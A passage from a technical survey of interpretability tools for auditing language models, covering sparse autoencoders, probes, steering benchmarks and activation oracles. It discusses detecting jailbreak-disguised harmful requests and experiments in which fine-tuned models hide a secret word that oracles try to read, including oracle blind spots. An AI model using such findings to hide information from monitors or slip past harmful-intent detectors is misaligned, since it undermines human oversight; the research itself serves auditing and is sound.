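where *L*ⱼ is the usual loss on example *j*. As *t* approaches zero this becomes the average, and as *t* grows it approaches the largest single loss, so examples that the dictionary rebuilds badly count for more. It improved coverage of rare concepts at some cost to how precisely the features could control them. Both remedies have a limit for auditing. Someone has to suspect physics, or deception, before collecting the extra data, and the altered loss only helps with concepts that appear in the data at all.

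More recent presence tests compare features with human labels instead of written explanations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this for image models, partly with annotated bird photographs. Purple underparts are very rare in that collection, and none of the four images retrieved for this attribute had them. The paper also reports that the match between features and labels improved as the dictionary grew, even for an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. Templeton and colleagues limited the risk of accidental matches by considering only five features per concept, but tests that search a whole dictionary need an untrained SAE for comparison.

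A missing feature does not mean that the information is missing from the rebuilt activation. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested this idea by actually holding a concept out of an SAE's training. They used a collection of images in ten classes and trained SAEs without one of them, the tench, a kind of fish. Combinations of features learned from the other classes could still partly detect it. Combinations help even with familiar concepts. In one SAE whose training did include the tench, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.446, and requiring five features to be active together raised it to 0.768. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the flagged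 images are tench, and how many of the tench get flagged.)

This is encouraging for someone who can use labelled tench to search for the right combination, but less useful to someone reading a list of active features without knowing to look for a fish. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also reports that both SAEs and linear probes fail on new combinations of known concepts in synthetic data.

### Features on new kinds of input

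Some features transfer well. Many in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to pictures of it, even though Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text. Some features for Python code, however, transferred to related programming languages such as Java but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

When a feature fails on new inputs, the fault may lie with the dictionary or with the choice of feature. Four scores on the new inputs help to separate these:

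- a probe on the raw activations, which checks that the model has the information in a usable form
- a probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations, which checks that the dictionary has kept it
- the best single feature, picked using labels from the new inputs, which checks whether one feature captures the concept
- the feature that looked best on the old inputs, which is the one a user would have had

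A large drop between the first two scores means the dictionary failed, and a drop between the last two means selection failed. A drop in the middle means the information is spread over several features, which may be a flaw in the dictionary or just how the model represents the concept.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on raw activations across 113 classification tasks, mostly in Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differed most between the task's two classes. When training data were plentiful and similar to the test data, adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered the set's performance. SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. For eight tasks, the researchers tested the probes on a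 different kind of input from the training data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes on raw activations generally held up better than the SAE probes.

They first suspected that the SAE probes relied on features that were only coincidentally correlated with the right answer. To test this, they had one language model describe eight features for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance, then removed the least relevant. On two of the tasks, cutting the eight features to one raised the AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the inputs, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

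In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the relevant feature was too narrow. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and it responded less to each of the 15 translations they tried than to the English. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this difference between languages. There could be a separate feature for the French phrase, but a search on English examples would be unlikely to pick it.

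That possibility is the main finding of Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, who studied whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. They searched a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2, using 2,000 questions that came with a passage which might or might not contain the answer. The best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on more questions of this kind, and a linear probe about 0.9. The researchers then tested both on four other datasets:

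- similar questions about short passages
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contained an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a person, who was either a celebrity or an invented name

The features ranged from near chance to better than the probe. Several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on the short passages, and some did well on the celebrity dataset, where the probe did badly. The features and the probe all did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. The celebrity dataset is the closest of these to a held-out concept because its labels depend on whether the person is famous, while in the other datasets one can label a question by checking whether the prompt contains what is needed.

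Features picked on the original questions generally did worse when they came from an earlier layer. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched that layer again with labels from the other datasets, they found different features that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. Using several features at once improved accuracy on the original questions, but on the new datasets it did not beat the best single feature.

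The dictionary therefore contained useful features that the standard search missed. This is a failure of feature selection, and partly of the dictionary too, because the researchers found no single feature for answerability that works everywhere. A user with a new kind of unanswerable question would not know which of the specialised features to trust.

### Harmful intent, and the replies

Google DeepMind reported a widely discussed negative result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect users who ask Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, even when they disguise the request with a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to transfer better than an ordinary probe because it would be less able to pick up accidental cues.

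The fitting data combined harmful and harmless requests with four jailbreaks and with instructions that make a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking how many words it contains. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, including one to repeat the text in capitals. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate the fitting data. Around 20 features together could, and they did well on more data of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

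The team also fitted a probe to the SAE's rebuilt activations, which include the contributions of every feature, so a poor choice of features can't explain the probe's lower scores. It scored 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had therefore dropped information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have shown almost none of the loss.

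The researchers offered several explanations for the rest of the gap. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It might also represent accidental cues as neatly as real ones, in which case using few features gives no protection against those cues. They also acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. An early SAE probe had relied on a feature for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before fitting the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same cue.

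The experiment and other negative results led the team to put less work into SAEs. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the experiment tested for the wrong thing. A linear probe is meant to find whatever concept the labels define, while an SAE is meant to find the concepts the model uses. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the one in the human labels, a good SAE would capture the model's concept and score worse on those labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

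Zhang and colleagues later found mismatches of this kind in a much simpler case, the first letter of a word. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and, for each letter, took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the words starting with it. Only 5% of these features matched their letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it represented something like "b near the start". It is hard to say whether the model has this concept or only the SAE does. Either way, an auditor who trusted the label "starts with b" would be wrong about new words.

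The objection is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to catch harmful requests. The linear probe transferred almost perfectly, so the model did have a usable direction for the human concept.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, defended SAEs as most useful when no available data can isolate the concept that a supervised tool would need. Suppose a classifier has to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its data are men and all the nurses are women. Someone who notices the problem can switch off the SAE features that look related to gender, without any data on male nurses or female professors. A respondent doubted that this would come up often if a team put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well on this task, which made it weaker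 evidence than he had hoped.

Muhamed and colleagues used the same task to test their specialised SAEs, and accuracy rose by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy. However, they chose which features to switch off using balanced data, which included male nurses and female professors. The gain is evidence that the specialised SAEs contained better gender features, but the experiment doesn't test whether a person could find those features without such examples. Marks's argument depends on people being able to do that.

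### The dispute over steering scores

The disagreement about steering began with AxBench, where SAE features scored below even difference-in-means, although the concepts came from the features' own labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the labels were part of the problem. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but strengthening the feature may not make the model write about that concept. One feature in Gemma 2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school".

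Arad and colleagues therefore scored each feature by its effect on the output. They looked up the 20 tokens its direction should promote, ran the model on "In my experience," with the feature strengthened, and measured how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens became. This takes one run of the model and no data about the concept. Features rarely scored well both at recognising their tokens in the input and at promoting them in the output.

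They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score. The other methods' scores come from the original benchmark, which uses a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA, one of these methods, trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
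| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Same, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The impressive filtered scores leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, and the filter doesn't find a better feature for those concepts. If they were scored as zero, filtering could only lower the average. Filtering helps a user who wants to know which features will steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may find that its feature was filtered out.

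The repeated scores without a filter cover the full list, and they were already much higher than the original scores. At layer 31, this rise accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement. Arad and colleagues suggest that they drew different test instructions, or that the grading language model was inconsistent. The other methods' scores might also have changed in a new run, so we can't tell from the table how SAEs compare with them.

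Other researchers have also found that the choice of feature matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that picking features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token raised SAE steering scores on all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to work about as well, which suggests the SAE has split the concept among them.

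The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026). They relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which are question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them.

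On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, which is well above difference-in-means but below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so features that matched the tags well were usually also good at steering toward them. However, 100 random features with their original labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench. The dictionary is therefore unlikely to explain all of the poor result in AxBench, since the same kind of SAE did much better with other features, labels and strengths.

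But Jørgensen and Hansen did not test LoRA or difference-in-means on their own concepts, which may be easier than AxBench's. Prompting, which they did test, also improved with the new labels. The grades for whether the concept appeared in the text are more convincing evidence, because on those grades the features nearly matched prompting with the same labels.

Their method also starts from the features that match best, so it shows that many features can steer but not how many concepts have such a feature. A fairer test for an auditor would fix the list of concepts first, run every method on all of them and score the SAE zero on any concept for which it has no matching feature. The list would also have to include rare concepts, since Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that their 50-post minimum helped partly by favouring popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned.

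## Sparse autoencoders tested against known features

When an SAE for a real model has no feature for some concept, it is hard to tell why. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept, the model may never have represented it, or the model's own concept may differ from the human label. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by making the activations themselves. They pick a set of directions, add up a few of them to produce each activation, and train an SAE on the results. The chosen directions are the true features, so researchers can count how many the SAE found.

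Tests against known features should be easy for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The assumption behind SAEs, that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, is true in these tests but may be only roughly true of a language model.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space. Calling these true features **f**ᵢ, they generated each activation as

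*h* = Σ *b*ᵢ *c*ᵢ **f**ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is a random positive strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. In one version of the test, all features were equally frequent. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare concepts in real text.

The researchers trained four types of SAE, giving each one the correct dictionary size (3,200) and the correct number of active features (20). The types differ mainly in how they keep most strengths at zero:

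- TopK keeps the 20 largest strengths for every activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more than 20 and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka SAEs also have to rebuild each activation from only the first part of the dictionary, which pushes common concepts to the front.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared two scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

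1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean of *h*‖²).

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. The recovery score for a true feature is the cosine similarity between that feature and the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

When the true features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies were unequal, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent, much as Templeton and colleagues found for concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

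A wrong dictionary can do this well because the space is crowded. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.36, so many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation. TopK succeeded, which shows that the activations contained enough information to find the true features, at least when all were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of features active at once left fewer alternative dictionaries that training could settle on.

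### Random dictionaries on real activations

Real models come with no list of true features to check SAEs against, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn very little and checked whether they scored much lower than ordinary SAEs on the usual metrics. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, the decoder learns its directions, but the activation patterns are random apart from a learned threshold. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

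The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. The middle score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant SAE feature, where guessing gives 0.5. In one example of causal editing, the researchers copy some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

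| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Written descriptions of the two SAEs' features were also about equally good. A language model that used them to predict which texts activate a feature had an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

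Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their three baselines match trained SAEs, but this relies on picking the best baseline for each score. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing, though often by a surprisingly small margin.

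The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95 to the starting point, limits the cosine with a learned direction to about 0.31. It still scored 0.637 for single-feature accuracy and 0.681 for causal editing, so the researchers' main point holds up fairly well.

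Some of the similar scores reflect a weak test. On Llama, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and classified at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because a useless dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one on this test, a baseline score between the two is almost no evidence about whether the trained features are real.

### Familiar features in new combinations

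*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses synthetic activations in which every feature appears during training, but some features appear together only in the test. These new combinations alone can make a linear probe fail, even if it was perfect on its training data.

The simplest example has three features in a two-dimensional space, with directions **a**₁, **a**₂ and **a**₃ and strengths *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ between 0 and 1. The training activations combine features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3. The test activations combine features 1 and 3. The probe's task is to predict whether *z*₁ is above 0.5.

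Suppose the directions are 120° apart, with **a**₁ of length 2 and the others of length 1. To ignore feature 2, the probe's direction *w* has to be perpendicular to **a**₂. In two dimensions this leaves only one line to choose from, and **a**₃ is not perpendicular to it. After scaling, the probe's score is therefore

*w* · *h* = *z*₁ − *z*₃/2.

When features 1 and 2 are active, the score is exactly *z*₁, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. When features 2 and 3 are active, *z*₁ is zero and the score is never above zero, so the probe is also correct. But when features 1 and 3 are active, feature 3 lowers the score, and the probe misses every case where *z*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + *z*₃/2. If the strengths are spread evenly, it misses half of the cases it should catch, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

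The active features can still be identified from the activation, because at most two are active and only one pair of directions can produce any given activation. A method that searches for the few features that add up to the activation can find that pair, but no linear probe can do so for all three combinations.

The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at once. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training and only with features from the second half in the test. The researchers compared linear probes and several types of SAE with FISTA, a standard algorithm that takes a dictionary and searches for a sparse set of strengths separately for each activation. An SAE's encoder computes the strengths in one pass, using weights learned from the training data.

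Given the true dictionary, FISTA gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size, so the task is solvable. To learn the dictionary as well, the researchers alternated between running FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, this reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more features, it no longer found the right directions and was less accurate than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

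An SAE can fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder picks the wrong features. To separate these errors, the researchers kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They then paired SAE features one-to-one with true features and averaged the correlation between their strengths, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. Most SAEs scored about 0.15–0.4 with either their own encoder or FISTA. The alternating method, which learns its own dictionary, scored about 0.75–0.95 at the sizes where it worked. Tuning FISTA's sparsity penalty helped somewhat. With 5,000 features, it raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while using the true dictionary gave a score of about 0.95.

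Most of the error therefore came from the dictionary, because the SAE directions had roughly the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. Encoders can also fail on their own. In the three-feature example, an SAE with a larger encoder recovered the strengths almost perfectly on combinations from training, but it encoded the new combination as one of those.

### Scores for a dictionary with known answers

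*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the models they describe.

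The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones. An algorithm pairs SAE features with true features, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With **d**ⱼ as the SAE's directions, all of length 1, the score is

MCC = (1/*m*) Σ |**d**ⱼ · **f**ᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the *m* matched pairs. The correlation score in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* has the same name but compares strengths. An SAE with perfect directions and a bad encoder would score 1 by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's definition and much lower by the other.

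Uniqueness checks for duplicates. For each SAE feature, one finds the nearest true feature, then counts how many different true features come up:

uniqueness = (number of different nearest true features) / (number of SAE features).

If ten SAE features all copied "dog", each would match a true feature perfectly, but together they would count only once.

Neither score measures coverage of the true features. An SAE with 4,096 perfect, distinct features would score 1 on both while missing the other 12,288, three quarters of the total. Measuring coverage requires averaging over the true features, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

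Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC on this benchmark despite poor reconstruction. They also had the best F1 score, about 0.88, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each SAE feature as a detector for its nearest true feature. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance while their MCC fell, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activations.

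Linear probes, fitted with the true labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each probe had its own tuned threshold, while an SAE feature counted as active whenever its strength was above zero.

### Do the usual benchmarks track recovery?

Researchers usually compare SAEs for real models with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recreated three of its tests on the synthetic data:

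- Sparse probing fits a small probe to a few SAE features, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) turns the professors-and-nurses task into a score, which measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when the features for the unwanted cue are off.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the SAE features that matter most for one class and checks whether the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for other classes.

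Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types and computed the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC. A good test should have a correlation close to +1. The table shows how the correlation depends on the number of SAE features that the test uses or switches off.

| Test | Few features | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined concepts (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
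| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery reasonably well but is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate on single concepts, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is uninformative at its usual setting of ten features. When Chanin tested a perfect dictionary, containing the 4,096 most common true features with their exact strengths, SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though the metric otherwise looks acceptable at ten features.

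These tests covered the features that an SAE of this size could be expected to learn. As a control, Chanin repeated sparse probing on rarer features, which the SAEs probably lacked. The correlations with MCC ranged from −0.41 to +0.23. This is a good result for a control, since an SAE shouldn't get credit for concepts it doesn't track. But SAEs that matched the true features better were not reliably better at detecting concepts outside their dictionaries, so a high score on familiar concepts would be poor evidence about held-out ones.

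On real SAEs, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Noise is another problem. When Chanin reran the tests on one SAE with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the ten-feature TPP score was 39% of its average. It was only 0.2% for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, but even this version could barely separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, four of which measured reconstruction.

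Chanin also shuffled the directions in a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature kept its activation strengths but received another feature's direction. The sparse probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857) and the score for written descriptions stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder directions. An SAE could therefore pass both tests and still be useless for steering, which depends on those directions. The causal editing score did fall, from 0.697 to 0.290.

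### From synthetic activations to language models

The main reason to trust the synthetic results is that they reproduce patterns seen in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, that matching pursuit SAEs also do poorly there despite good reconstruction, and that supervised probes beat SAE features in both settings. These parallels make similar causes plausible, but they don't show how large the failures are in a language model. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the researchers had to guess these settings.

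The results also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and again found that TopK did best, with an average cosine of 0.64 when 20 features were active. Matryoshka did worst at 0.31, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it above BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores. Korznikov and colleagues' result for three of the four types may therefore reflect their training settings as much as the designs.

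Their 100-dimensional space was also unusually crowded. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found in experiments that identifying *k* active features among *n* took roughly 2*k* ln(*n*/*k*) dimensions, even with the true dictionary. By that rule, Korznikov and colleagues' activations would need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as they had. SynthSAEBench would need about 420 and has 768. A language model with a million features and 100 active at once would need about 1,840, fewer than Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. If those guesses about language models are roughly right, SynthSAEBench is the better guide to them.

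Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the success of TopK SAEs was an artefact of the synthetic set-up, because on real activations the frozen versions scored about as well as the trained one. But their own experiments show that those scores don't measure feature recovery, so it remains unknown whether TopK SAEs find more of a real model's features.

The prediction that linear probes will fail is also unconfirmed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* cites a theoretical estimate that linear methods would need about 20,000 dimensions for a million features, far more than most models have. But ordinary probes have often transferred better than SAEs on real activations, including in Google DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks. Those tests did not systematically withhold combinations of concepts, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* notes that no public benchmark does. Its own test on Gemma-2-2B used ordinary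 text classification, where the alternating method scored 95.8%, raw probes 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%.

Real models provide better evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) couldn't count true features, so they checked whether SAEs trained on different amounts of data learned the same ones. They used a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 500 million tokens as the reference. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

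Agreement between two SAEs doesn't prove that their features are the model's own, since both could make the same mistakes. But when they disagree this much, at least one of them has failed to find the model's true features, if a unique set exists. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. If quite different dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data alone will not make SAEs agree.

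## Activation verbalizers: reading out what they were not trained to say

An SAE can only identify concepts that have a feature in its dictionary. An activation verbalizer outputs ordinary text, so it could in principle identify any concept that has a name. Whether it does depends on its training, which differs greatly between the two main designs.

### Two ways to train a verbalizer

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h*:

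*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further tuning.

Training adjusts a small set of extra weights until the oracle's answers match known ones. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions a model has received, such as what tone it should take. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the rest, which need no labels, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the text the activations came from.

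A natural language autoencoder has no question and no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its verbalizer, which describes an activation *h* in words *z*, and its reconstructor *R* together to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

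Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in a text, then trained both networks on its summaries. After this stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to 60–80%. The loss doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from their style keep the text readable.

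### Questions and facts from outside the training data

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, including ones about news topics and languages. The oracles did clearly better than untrained copies of the same models, which were close to chance. However, a held-out dataset can still involve concepts that appeared in training. For example, the training texts included sentences in particular languages, so identifying a language may not have been entirely new.

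An oracle could also do well on these datasets by working out roughly what the text was and then classifying it. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on made-up biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person, so the answers were in the model but not in the text. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

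Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference to its score. These scores are low, but nobody knows how high a perfect oracle would score. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so the activations may have encoded the facts only weakly.

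The secret-word test also uses information that is missing from the text. On 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each hiding a different word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. The oracle also beat earlier activation-reading methods on two other kinds of secret, but a method that used only prompts beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

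More varied training data helped. Training on all three kinds of example gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, adding the task of predicting nearby text improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed at 400,000. This seems to suggest that an oracle should get better at reading a concept the more of that concept its training activations contain.

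### A blind spot for the oracle's own word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where the opposite happened. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). For each word, two cooperative copies gave hints and two strict copies usually refused to reveal the word. Within each pair, one copy trained only on the secret-word game and the other on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

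The researchers then trained oracles on activations from these copies and one oracle on activations from the original model. All the oracles had the same training questions and answers. When the model under test was hiding "leaf", for example, there were three kinds of oracle to compare:

- the base oracle, trained on activations from the original model
- the own oracle, trained on activations from a model that was also hiding "leaf"
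- cross oracles, trained on activations from models hiding one of the other words

The own oracle did worst, even though it had the most training on this kind of model. The table shows how often each oracle named the word for the cooperative copies that trained only on the game, averaged over the five words.

| What the model was doing | Base oracle | Cross oracles | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
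| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Responding to a demand to reveal it | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply to a request for a hint | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva emphasise the gap between the own and cross oracles, but the cross oracles had also become much worse than the base oracle. When the reply was neutral and gave no clue to the word, such as "I understand.", the cross oracles almost completely stopped working. Training on a fine-tuned model's activations therefore made an oracle worse at reading hidden words in general, and worse still at reading one particular word.

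To check whether the blind spot came from the oracle or the model under test, the researchers fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". While this model gave hints, the "leaf" oracle assigned an average probability of 0.011 to "leaf" and 0.239 to "moon". The "moon" oracle assigned 0.069 to "leaf" and 0.143 to "moon". Each oracle was worse than the other at reading its own word from the same activations, so the blind spot comes from the oracle.

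The effect was much smaller in other conditions. For cooperative copies also trained on ordinary chat, the own oracles named the word in 66% of hints and the cross oracles in 73%. For strict copies trained only on the game, the figures were 37% and 39%, with the base oracle at 44%. The large effect comes from narrow fine-tuning of one small model, and a typical chat model has much more varied training.

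### Decodable and reported

A concept is decodable from some activations if a probe can recover it, and reported if the verbalizer names it when asked. Bersia and Gaintseva wanted to know whether the secret word was no longer decodable from the own oracles' activations, or was still decodable but not reported.

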